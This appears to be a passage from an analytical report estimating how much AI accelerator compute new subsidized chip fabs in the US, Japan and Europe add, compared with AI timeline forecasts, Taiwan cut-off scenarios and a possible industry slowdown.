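With 10% more compute and threefold annual growth, that is 12 × 0.095 ÷ 1.10, or about one month. Slower growth makes the same 10% worth more time:

| Annual growth in installed compute | Share added in the last 12 months | Time gained from 10% more compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 50% | 1.7 months |
| 2.5 times | 60% | 1.2 months |
| 3 times | 67% | 1.0 month |
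| 3.3 times | 70% | 1.0 month |

The next table applies this to the three cases with growth of 2.5 times a year, the upper end of the range that looked plausible through 2030. The 2029 share is halfway between the 2028 and 2030 shares, and the share before 2028 is half the 2028 share. Wafers from the new fabs are assumed to carry the same mix of accelerators as other wafers.

| | Low | Middle | High |
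|---|---|---|---|
| Share of installed compute, end of 2028 | 2% | 5% | 14% |
| Time gained by then | 0.3 months | 0.7 months | 2 months |
| Share of installed compute, end of 2030 | 3–4% | 12% | 31% |
| Time gained by then | 0.5 months | 1.7 months | 5 months |

The result for 2030 depends little on how fast compute grows. In the middle case, the gain is 2 months if compute doubles each year and 1.4 months if it grows 3.3 times a year. Faster growth raises the new fabs' share of the stock, but this is partly offset because each percent of compute takes less time to add.

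The gain is a worldwide average. A single lab that got most of its chips from Arizona could gain much more, leaving less compute for labs that didn't.

### What moves the result most

The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others at their middle values, which give about 500,000 accelerator wafers in 2030.

| Assumption changed | Accelerator wafers in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Share for accelerators at Arizona fabs 2–5 and Kumamoto: 25% or 80% | 300,000 or 750,000 |
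| Intel and Samsung: no accelerator wafers, or 20,000 a month | 440,000 or 680,000 |
| Arizona fabs 4 and 5: not open, or at 75% on average | 430,000 or 650,000 |
| Arizona fab 3: a year late with a slow ramp | 420,000 |

The share of wafers that goes to accelerators matters more than any construction date, and companies can change it much faster than they can build a fab. If accelerator designers outbid Apple and AMD for wafers in Arizona, the site could supply half again as much AI compute without another building. But most of that gain would not increase the global supply of AI compute, because Apple and AMD would then need wafers from Taiwan that AI companies could have bought.

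The new fabs' share also depends on world demand, and the 3.5 million wafers assumed for 2030 could be too low. TSMC should be making around 200,000 3 nm wafers a month in 2027. If 86% of those go to AI, that would be about 2 million wafers in the year at that node alone, though not all for accelerators. If accelerators use 5 million wafers in 2030, the middle estimate of the new fabs' share falls from 14% to 10%.

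Raising the number of accelerators per wafer from 6.4 to 15 more than doubles the GPU count for the new fabs, but it does the same for wafers made in Taiwan, so the shares and the months stay the same.

### Would Taiwan have made these wafers anyway?

All the figures so far count every wafer from the new fabs as an addition to world supply, although TSMC would have made some of them in Taiwan anyway.

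Most of the wafers that Arizona fab 2 makes in 2028 would probably not have been made otherwise, because TSMC could not have built an equivalent fab in Taiwan at short notice once the 3 nm shortage began. TSMC is short of both staff and cleanrooms there. The expert interviewed for Global Semi Research expected three further 3 nm phases in Taiwan to slip to 2028, because TSMC lacked the staff to start up several at once and was prioritizing 2 nm.

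The staff shortage also suggests that the Arizona fabs may partly replace capacity in Taiwan rather than add to it, since TSMC has sent experienced technicians from Taiwan to Phoenix. Tools are scarce too, and TSMC can't use a lithography machine in Taiwan if it's installed in Arizona. These shared limits matter more over a longer period, because TSMC has time to choose where to build each fab. By 2030 it could have built much of the same capacity in Taiwan, if it found enough land and electricity.

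Accelerator wafers from Intel and Samsung are more likely than TSMC's to add to total supply, because neither company would have built in Taiwan. Samsung could have made some of its wafers in South Korea, though. JPMorgan reports that some TSMC customers have begun to evaluate both companies because they can't get enough from TSMC.

Nobody has measured how much of the output is additional. If three-quarters of the 2028 output is additional, the middle estimate of the gain for that year falls from 0.7 months to about 0.5. If a quarter to a half of the 2030 output is additional, the estimate for that year falls from 1.7 months to between 0.4 and 0.8.

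Some subsidized fabs could even reduce the world's chip supply, because TSMC builds faster in Taiwan. If a fab that makes 25,000 wafers a month opens a year later in Arizona than it would have in Tainan, the world loses 300,000 wafers. This holds only if TSMC would have had a site, power and staff ready in Taiwan.

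## Before, during or after: the fabs set against AI forecasts

Some forecasters now expect AI to take over AI research in 2027, when TSMC's second Arizona fab will only just have opened. If that happens around 2029 instead, several of the new US fabs will still be increasing production. By late 2032, nearly all of them should be at full output. The fabs could also matter regardless of AI timing, for example by supplying some chips if a war or blockade cuts off Taiwan.

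### What forecasters expect

In November 2026, several forecasters moved their dates earlier, mainly because of one study of the AI company Anthropic. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks there. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speedup, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

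Five days later the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published new forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The forecasters all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, meaning roughly that an AI company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also forecast Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could do all white-collar work. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

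AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) used an easier milestone, the Automated Coder. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

Other forecasters talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no agreed definition:

- Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026).
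- The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AI that beats the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times what a person costs.
- The annual *State of AI Report* gives no definition, as Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out.
- On the forecasting site Metaculus, the "first general AI system" must also be able to control a robot well enough to assemble a model car.

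| Forecast made | Forecaster | Milestone | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late November 2026 | Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | AGI | 65% by 2028 |
| November 2026 | AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| November 2026 | AI Futures Project | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| October 2026 | Demis Hassabis | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |
| October 2026 | *State of AI Report* | AGI, undefined | 2027 |
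| September 2026 | OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a target) |
| August 2026 | Brendan Halstead, AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030 |
| July 2026 | Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| April–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute panel | AGI | Median 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
| April 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | Medians mid-2028 and mid-2030 |

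Nearly all the recent revisions to AI forecasts have moved the dates earlier. In December 2025 Hassabis still thought AGI could be five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). His colleague Legg raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia.

The 2027 forecasts depend heavily on METR's study, which covers only Anthropic. Outsiders can't check the study because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also warned that its measure covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Either problem would make the speedup look larger than it is.

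The AI Futures Project tried several ways of turning METR's figure into a date. When it kept only the runs of its existing model that matched METR's estimate, the median for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", the ability to pick promising experiments, gave July or September 2027. Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028, although METR considered such informal estimates very weak evidence.

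Lifland's own median moved from about 2030 to 2027, a bigger shift than TSMC has made to any subsidized fab's date. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecast dates should be earlier but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Before METR's study, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at a little below 30%, up from about 15%.

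Recent track records favor forecasts with earlier dates over those with later ones. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI most. AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

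That is a reason to discount the 2050 median, which also predates METR's study. But 18 months of progress is a limited test of a forecast about nearly all office work, where cost and reliability matter more than test scores. Taken together, the forecasts suggest that an automated AI researcher is more likely than not by the end of 2029, with a substantial chance that it takes until the 2030s.

### The fabs on the same timeline

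The next table shows how far along each project should be if AI reaches such a threshold at the end of 2027 (early), at the end of 2029 (middle) or in October 2032 (late, the Metaculus date).

| Project | End of 2027 | End of 2029 | October 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, fab 1 | Full output | Full output | Full output |
| TSMC Arizona, fab 2 | First months of production | Full output | Full output |
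| TSMC Arizona, fab 3 | Tools going in | Ramping up, possibly full | Full output |
| TSMC Arizona, fabs 4 and 5 | Under construction | Just starting, or not yet open | Full output |
| Intel Arizona, Fab 62 | Tools going in | Ramping up, possibly full | Full output |
| Intel Ohio, first fab | Under construction | Under construction | Ramping up or full |
| Samsung Taylor, first fab | First months of production | Full output | Full output |
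| Samsung Taylor, second fab | Under construction | Tools going in | Full output or close to it |
| TSMC Kumamoto, fab 2 | Under construction | First phase ramping up | First phase full |
| Rapidus, AI chips | None | Small volumes at most | In production |
| TSMC packaging, Arizona | Under construction | About a year after opening | In production |
| New EU fab for AI chips | Not started or under construction | Under construction at best | Ramping up at best |

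If the AI threshold comes early, almost all of the new capacity will arrive after it. For an accelerator to ship by the end of 2027, its logic die must leave the fab by about early September, because the remaining steps take roughly 16 weeks. TSMC plans to start production at fab 2 in the third quarter, so only its first wafers could be ready in time.

If the threshold comes at a middle date, the fabs would still be ramping up production. Several large US fabs would be running, but fabs 4 and 5, Rapidus and Europe would have contributed little.

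A threshold in 2050 would make today's opening dates almost irrelevant, because Fab 2 would be 23 years old. It would matter more whether these first projects had led companies to keep building newer fabs in the same places.

### The argument that the fabs come too late

The case for ignoring the fabs has three premises:

1. The critical years for AI end by about 2029.
2. Fabs in the US, Japan and Europe will have little capacity until then.
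3. Capacity matters only if it arrives before AI crosses the threshold.

If all three are true, the projects can't affect how transformative AI turns out, whatever else they achieve.

The forecasts give dates for when AI will reach a milestone, but the years that decide the outcome could continue well past it, depending on how quickly AI improves once it can do research. So even someone who accepts the 2027 forecasts should be less sure that the critical years will be over by 2029.

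Halstead, an AI Futures Project author, treats the time from Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI as very uncertain. In the project's August update, he capped it at two, five or ten years in different runs of his model and left it uncapped in others. He also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the runs. If Automated Coder arrived in mid-2028 and Top-Expert-Dominating AI three years later, the critical years would last until mid-2031, when TSMC's first three Arizona fabs should be at full output.

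A much faster path is also possible. Lifland and colleagues describe a simple model by Tom Davidson in which AI reaches superintelligence in about a year if it can keep improving itself through better software alone. Mowshowitz thinks humanity could pass a point of no return in 2027, though he considers this unlikely. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that even most people in the AI safety community think the most extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

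For the world as a whole, the new fabs' capacity is small until then. In the middle estimate, they would move AI progress ahead by less than a month by the end of 2028. The forecasters' methods give results that differ by more than a year, so nobody could detect a gain that small.

The same wafers could matter much more to a single buyer. If a government reserved all the accelerators made from the 2028 wafers for one national project, that project could have between half and nearly all of the AI compute the world had at the start of 2026. The wafers would still need packaging and HBM, and no government has announced such a plan.

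The weakest premise is that capacity counts only if it comes before AI crosses the threshold. Compute also limits how widely companies can use AI afterward. In Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that faster progress could soon mean billions of AI agents better than the best humans at almost everything. Whether companies can run millions or billions of these agents depends on how many accelerators they have. AI researchers also need compute for experiments, so more chips can speed up the next round of improvements.

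If the threshold comes at the end of 2027 and installed compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, most of the world's AI compute two years later would have been installed after the threshold. In the middle estimate, the new fabs would have supplied about 9% of that later compute.

This reply fails if software improvements alone settle the outcome within a year. METR's study makes that somewhat more plausible. It found that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speedup, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But Anthropic may still have needed its growing supply of chips to benefit from better research tools.

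Another reply is that expected supply affects investment before the chips exist. Cloud companies have to arrange land and electricity years in advance, so expecting more accelerators in 2029 gives them a reason to start building now. Meta's Hyperion data center, for example, was due in late 2029 or 2030 as of Epoch AI's 2025 analysis of lead times.

The subsidized fabs probably have little effect on such decisions. A cloud company planning for 2030 cares about total supply, most of which will still come from Taiwan. Hyperion shows that at least one large buyer is investing for years after the earliest dates in AI forecasts.

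The argument that the fabs are irrelevant is therefore convincing if AI improves very quickly in 2027 or 2028 without needing many new chips. If that improvement comes later or more slowly, the fabs have a modest effect on world compute.

### Three ways to matter

The argument above is about total compute. The same fab could also protect supply in a crisis or bring production under a government's control, and each of these purposes has a different deadline.

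| Purpose | What must be ready | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Adding to world compute | Wafers that nobody would otherwise have made, with packaging and HBM available anywhere | Before or during the critical years for AI |
| Keeping some supply without Taiwan | Logic wafers, packaging, memory and substrates, all from outside Taiwan | Before the cut-off begins |
| Bringing production under domestic law | A working fab in the country, and preferably packaging too | Before the government needs to control the chips |

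The US already has some legal control over AI chips made abroad. Nvidia and most of the leading AI companies are subject to US law, and US export controls restrict sales of chips made in Taiwan. A domestic fab adds more direct powers. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can require a fab in Phoenix, but not one in Tainan, to fill certain orders first. Officials could also inspect the Phoenix plant and count its wafers.

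That control is incomplete while the dies go to Taiwan for packaging. A government that wants to track every accelerator, or direct a batch to a particular data center, would have to follow the dies to Taiwan and back. Companies probably won't both make and package accelerator logic in volume in the US until 2029, so the government wouldn't have full control over these steps until more than a year after fab 2 opens.

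Japan and Europe have more to gain from legal control because they have no chip designer comparable to Nvidia. If TSMC's second Kumamoto fab used all 6,000 wafers a month for accelerators, it could supply logic for 0.5–1.1 million Rubin-size GPUs a year, a large number for one country. But Japan would control only the wafers, while American companies would probably own the designs and Taiwan would do the packaging. Europe will have no comparable fab before 2030.

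### If Taiwan is cut off

Nobody knows whether or when China will blockade or invade Taiwan, so the table compares a cut-off lasting all of 2028 with one lasting all of 2030. It uses the middle estimates for wafers and assumes that TSMC's fabs in the US and Japan keep running and make only AI accelerators.

| | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers from TSMC in the US and Japan | 490,000 | 1.12 million |
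| As a share of the accelerator wafers the world would otherwise use | About 25% | About 32% |
| CoWoS packaging outside Taiwan | Very little before the end of the year | At least one TSMC plant in Arizona |
| Logic wafers that CoWoS plants outside Taiwan could package | Very few | About 200,000, if the US has 25,000 packaging wafers a month |
| Rubin-size GPUs from those wafers | Very few | 1.3–3 million |

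Logic wafers made in 2028 would be useful only later, once they could be packaged. TSMC could make 4 nm and 3 nm dies in Phoenix from its customers' existing designs, but packaging all of them would take about 60,000 packaging wafers a month, and Amkor and TSMC don't plan to open their US packaging plants until during that year. Even with some packaging by Intel and by Amkor's plants in South Korea, very few new accelerators would ship for most of 2028.

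By 2030 the US could maintain a small supply of accelerators. TSMC's Arizona plant, at the 25,000 packaging wafers a month assumed in the table, could package dies from about 6% of the wafers the world would otherwise use for accelerators. If installed compute would normally have grown to 2.5 times its starting level that year, it would instead grow by only about 9%.

With enough packaging for all 1.12 million wafers, installed compute would grow by almost 50%. In a 2030 crisis, extra packaging plants would therefore add more accelerators than extra fabs would.

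Samsung and Intel could not quickly replace the missing logic chips, because moving an accelerator to either would take two to three years. A cut-off in 2030 would be less damaging if companies had already qualified some designs there. Even a small order placed now would remove most of that delay.

If fighting spread, it could also disrupt shipments of HBM from South Korea and substrates from Japan. China might restrict exports of other materials. TSMC has begun looking into equipment with fewer rare-earth components to reduce this risk, according to a Reuters report cited by Observer.

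Unfinished fabs would become more valuable in a long crisis because toolmakers could fill empty cleanrooms in Arizona or Texas with machines meant for Taiwan. At the pace TSMC plans for fab 2, tools that arrived in early 2028 could begin making wafers in late 2028 or early 2029. The work might take longer because TSMC would have little help from its development teams in Taiwan.

A long cut-off would also change the AI forecasts. Existing data centers would keep running, but companies would have far less new compute for experiments and for running AI. If that delayed the threshold by several years, the surviving fabs would contribute much more before then.

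### What a slowdown would change

The AI Futures Project assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown in its forecasts, but some AI leaders are asking for one. In a September 12 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He asked for "an extra year or two". The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it.

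A delay of that length would matter for the fabs because their capacity rises quickly in 2028 and 2029. The table shows their share of the world's installed AI compute in the middle estimate, before subtracting wafers that Taiwan would have made anyway.

| Threshold reached at the end of | New fabs' share of installed AI compute |
|---|---|
| 2027 | About 3% |
| 2028 | About 5% |
| 2029 | About 8% |
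| 2030 | About 12% |

A two-year slowdown starting at the end of 2027 would raise the share from 3% to 8%. It would also move the threshold past the planned opening of TSMC's Arizona packaging plant. Governments would then have the legal powers that come with domestic production when they might need them to enforce an agreement.

Total compute would change far more than the fabs' share of it. If companies slowed research but kept buying chips, the world would have about six times as much AI compute after two years. AI could then advance very quickly when the slowdown ended, because companies could use the extra chips immediately.

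An agreement to limit compute could delay the fabs. Chipmakers would expect fewer orders, and a lack of orders has caused the longest delays so far. Early-stage projects, such as Arizona fabs 4 and 5, would be easier to postpone than fab 2, which already has a building and is getting its tools.

A much longer delay would give almost every project time to finish. The AI Futures Project's proposal, *Plan A*, would use global regulation to postpone superintelligence from around 2030 to 2040, according to Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*. By 2040 even a European fab that started with a new process could be at full output. Governments would then care more about who controlled the chips than about when the fabs opened.

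### Faster construction, less money or better algorithms

AI could help companies build fabs faster, though Epoch AI calls this very speculative. If AI halved the 38 months that Exyte allows for a US fab, one approved in January 2028 would start production in August 2029 instead of March 2031. Equipment could still delay the fab, since Epoch puts the delivery time for major tools at 12 to 18 months.

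Faster construction would increase supply after an early threshold, but it would help Taiwan as well as the US. It would also shorten the critical years. Halstead thinks that, given automated chip research and production, a transition of more than five years is quite unlikely.

A fall in AI investment would delay both AI progress and the new fabs, because labs would have less compute and chipmakers would postpone construction. There are small signs of caution even in the boom. In October, Tesla cut its 2026 capital spending forecast from more than $25 billion to about $20 billion, Observer reports. Wei said TSMC was planning prudently for 2027 because rising component prices were hurting consumer markets, according to Boston 25 News' *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US*.

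If AI demand fell, the fabs would add less to world supply even if they opened on time. TSMC would have spare capacity in Taiwan, where production is cheaper. The Arizona fabs would still insure against a cut-off of chips from Taiwan, but governments might have to pay more to keep them busy.

A research breakthrough could make the fabs less important for reaching the threshold. With installed compute growing by a factor of 2.5 each year, a method that halved the compute needed would be equivalent to about nine months of growth. In the middle estimate, the new fabs add the equivalent of at most 1.7 months of growth by the end of 2030. But cheaper AI could lead companies to run many more copies, so demand for accelerators might rise after the breakthrough.
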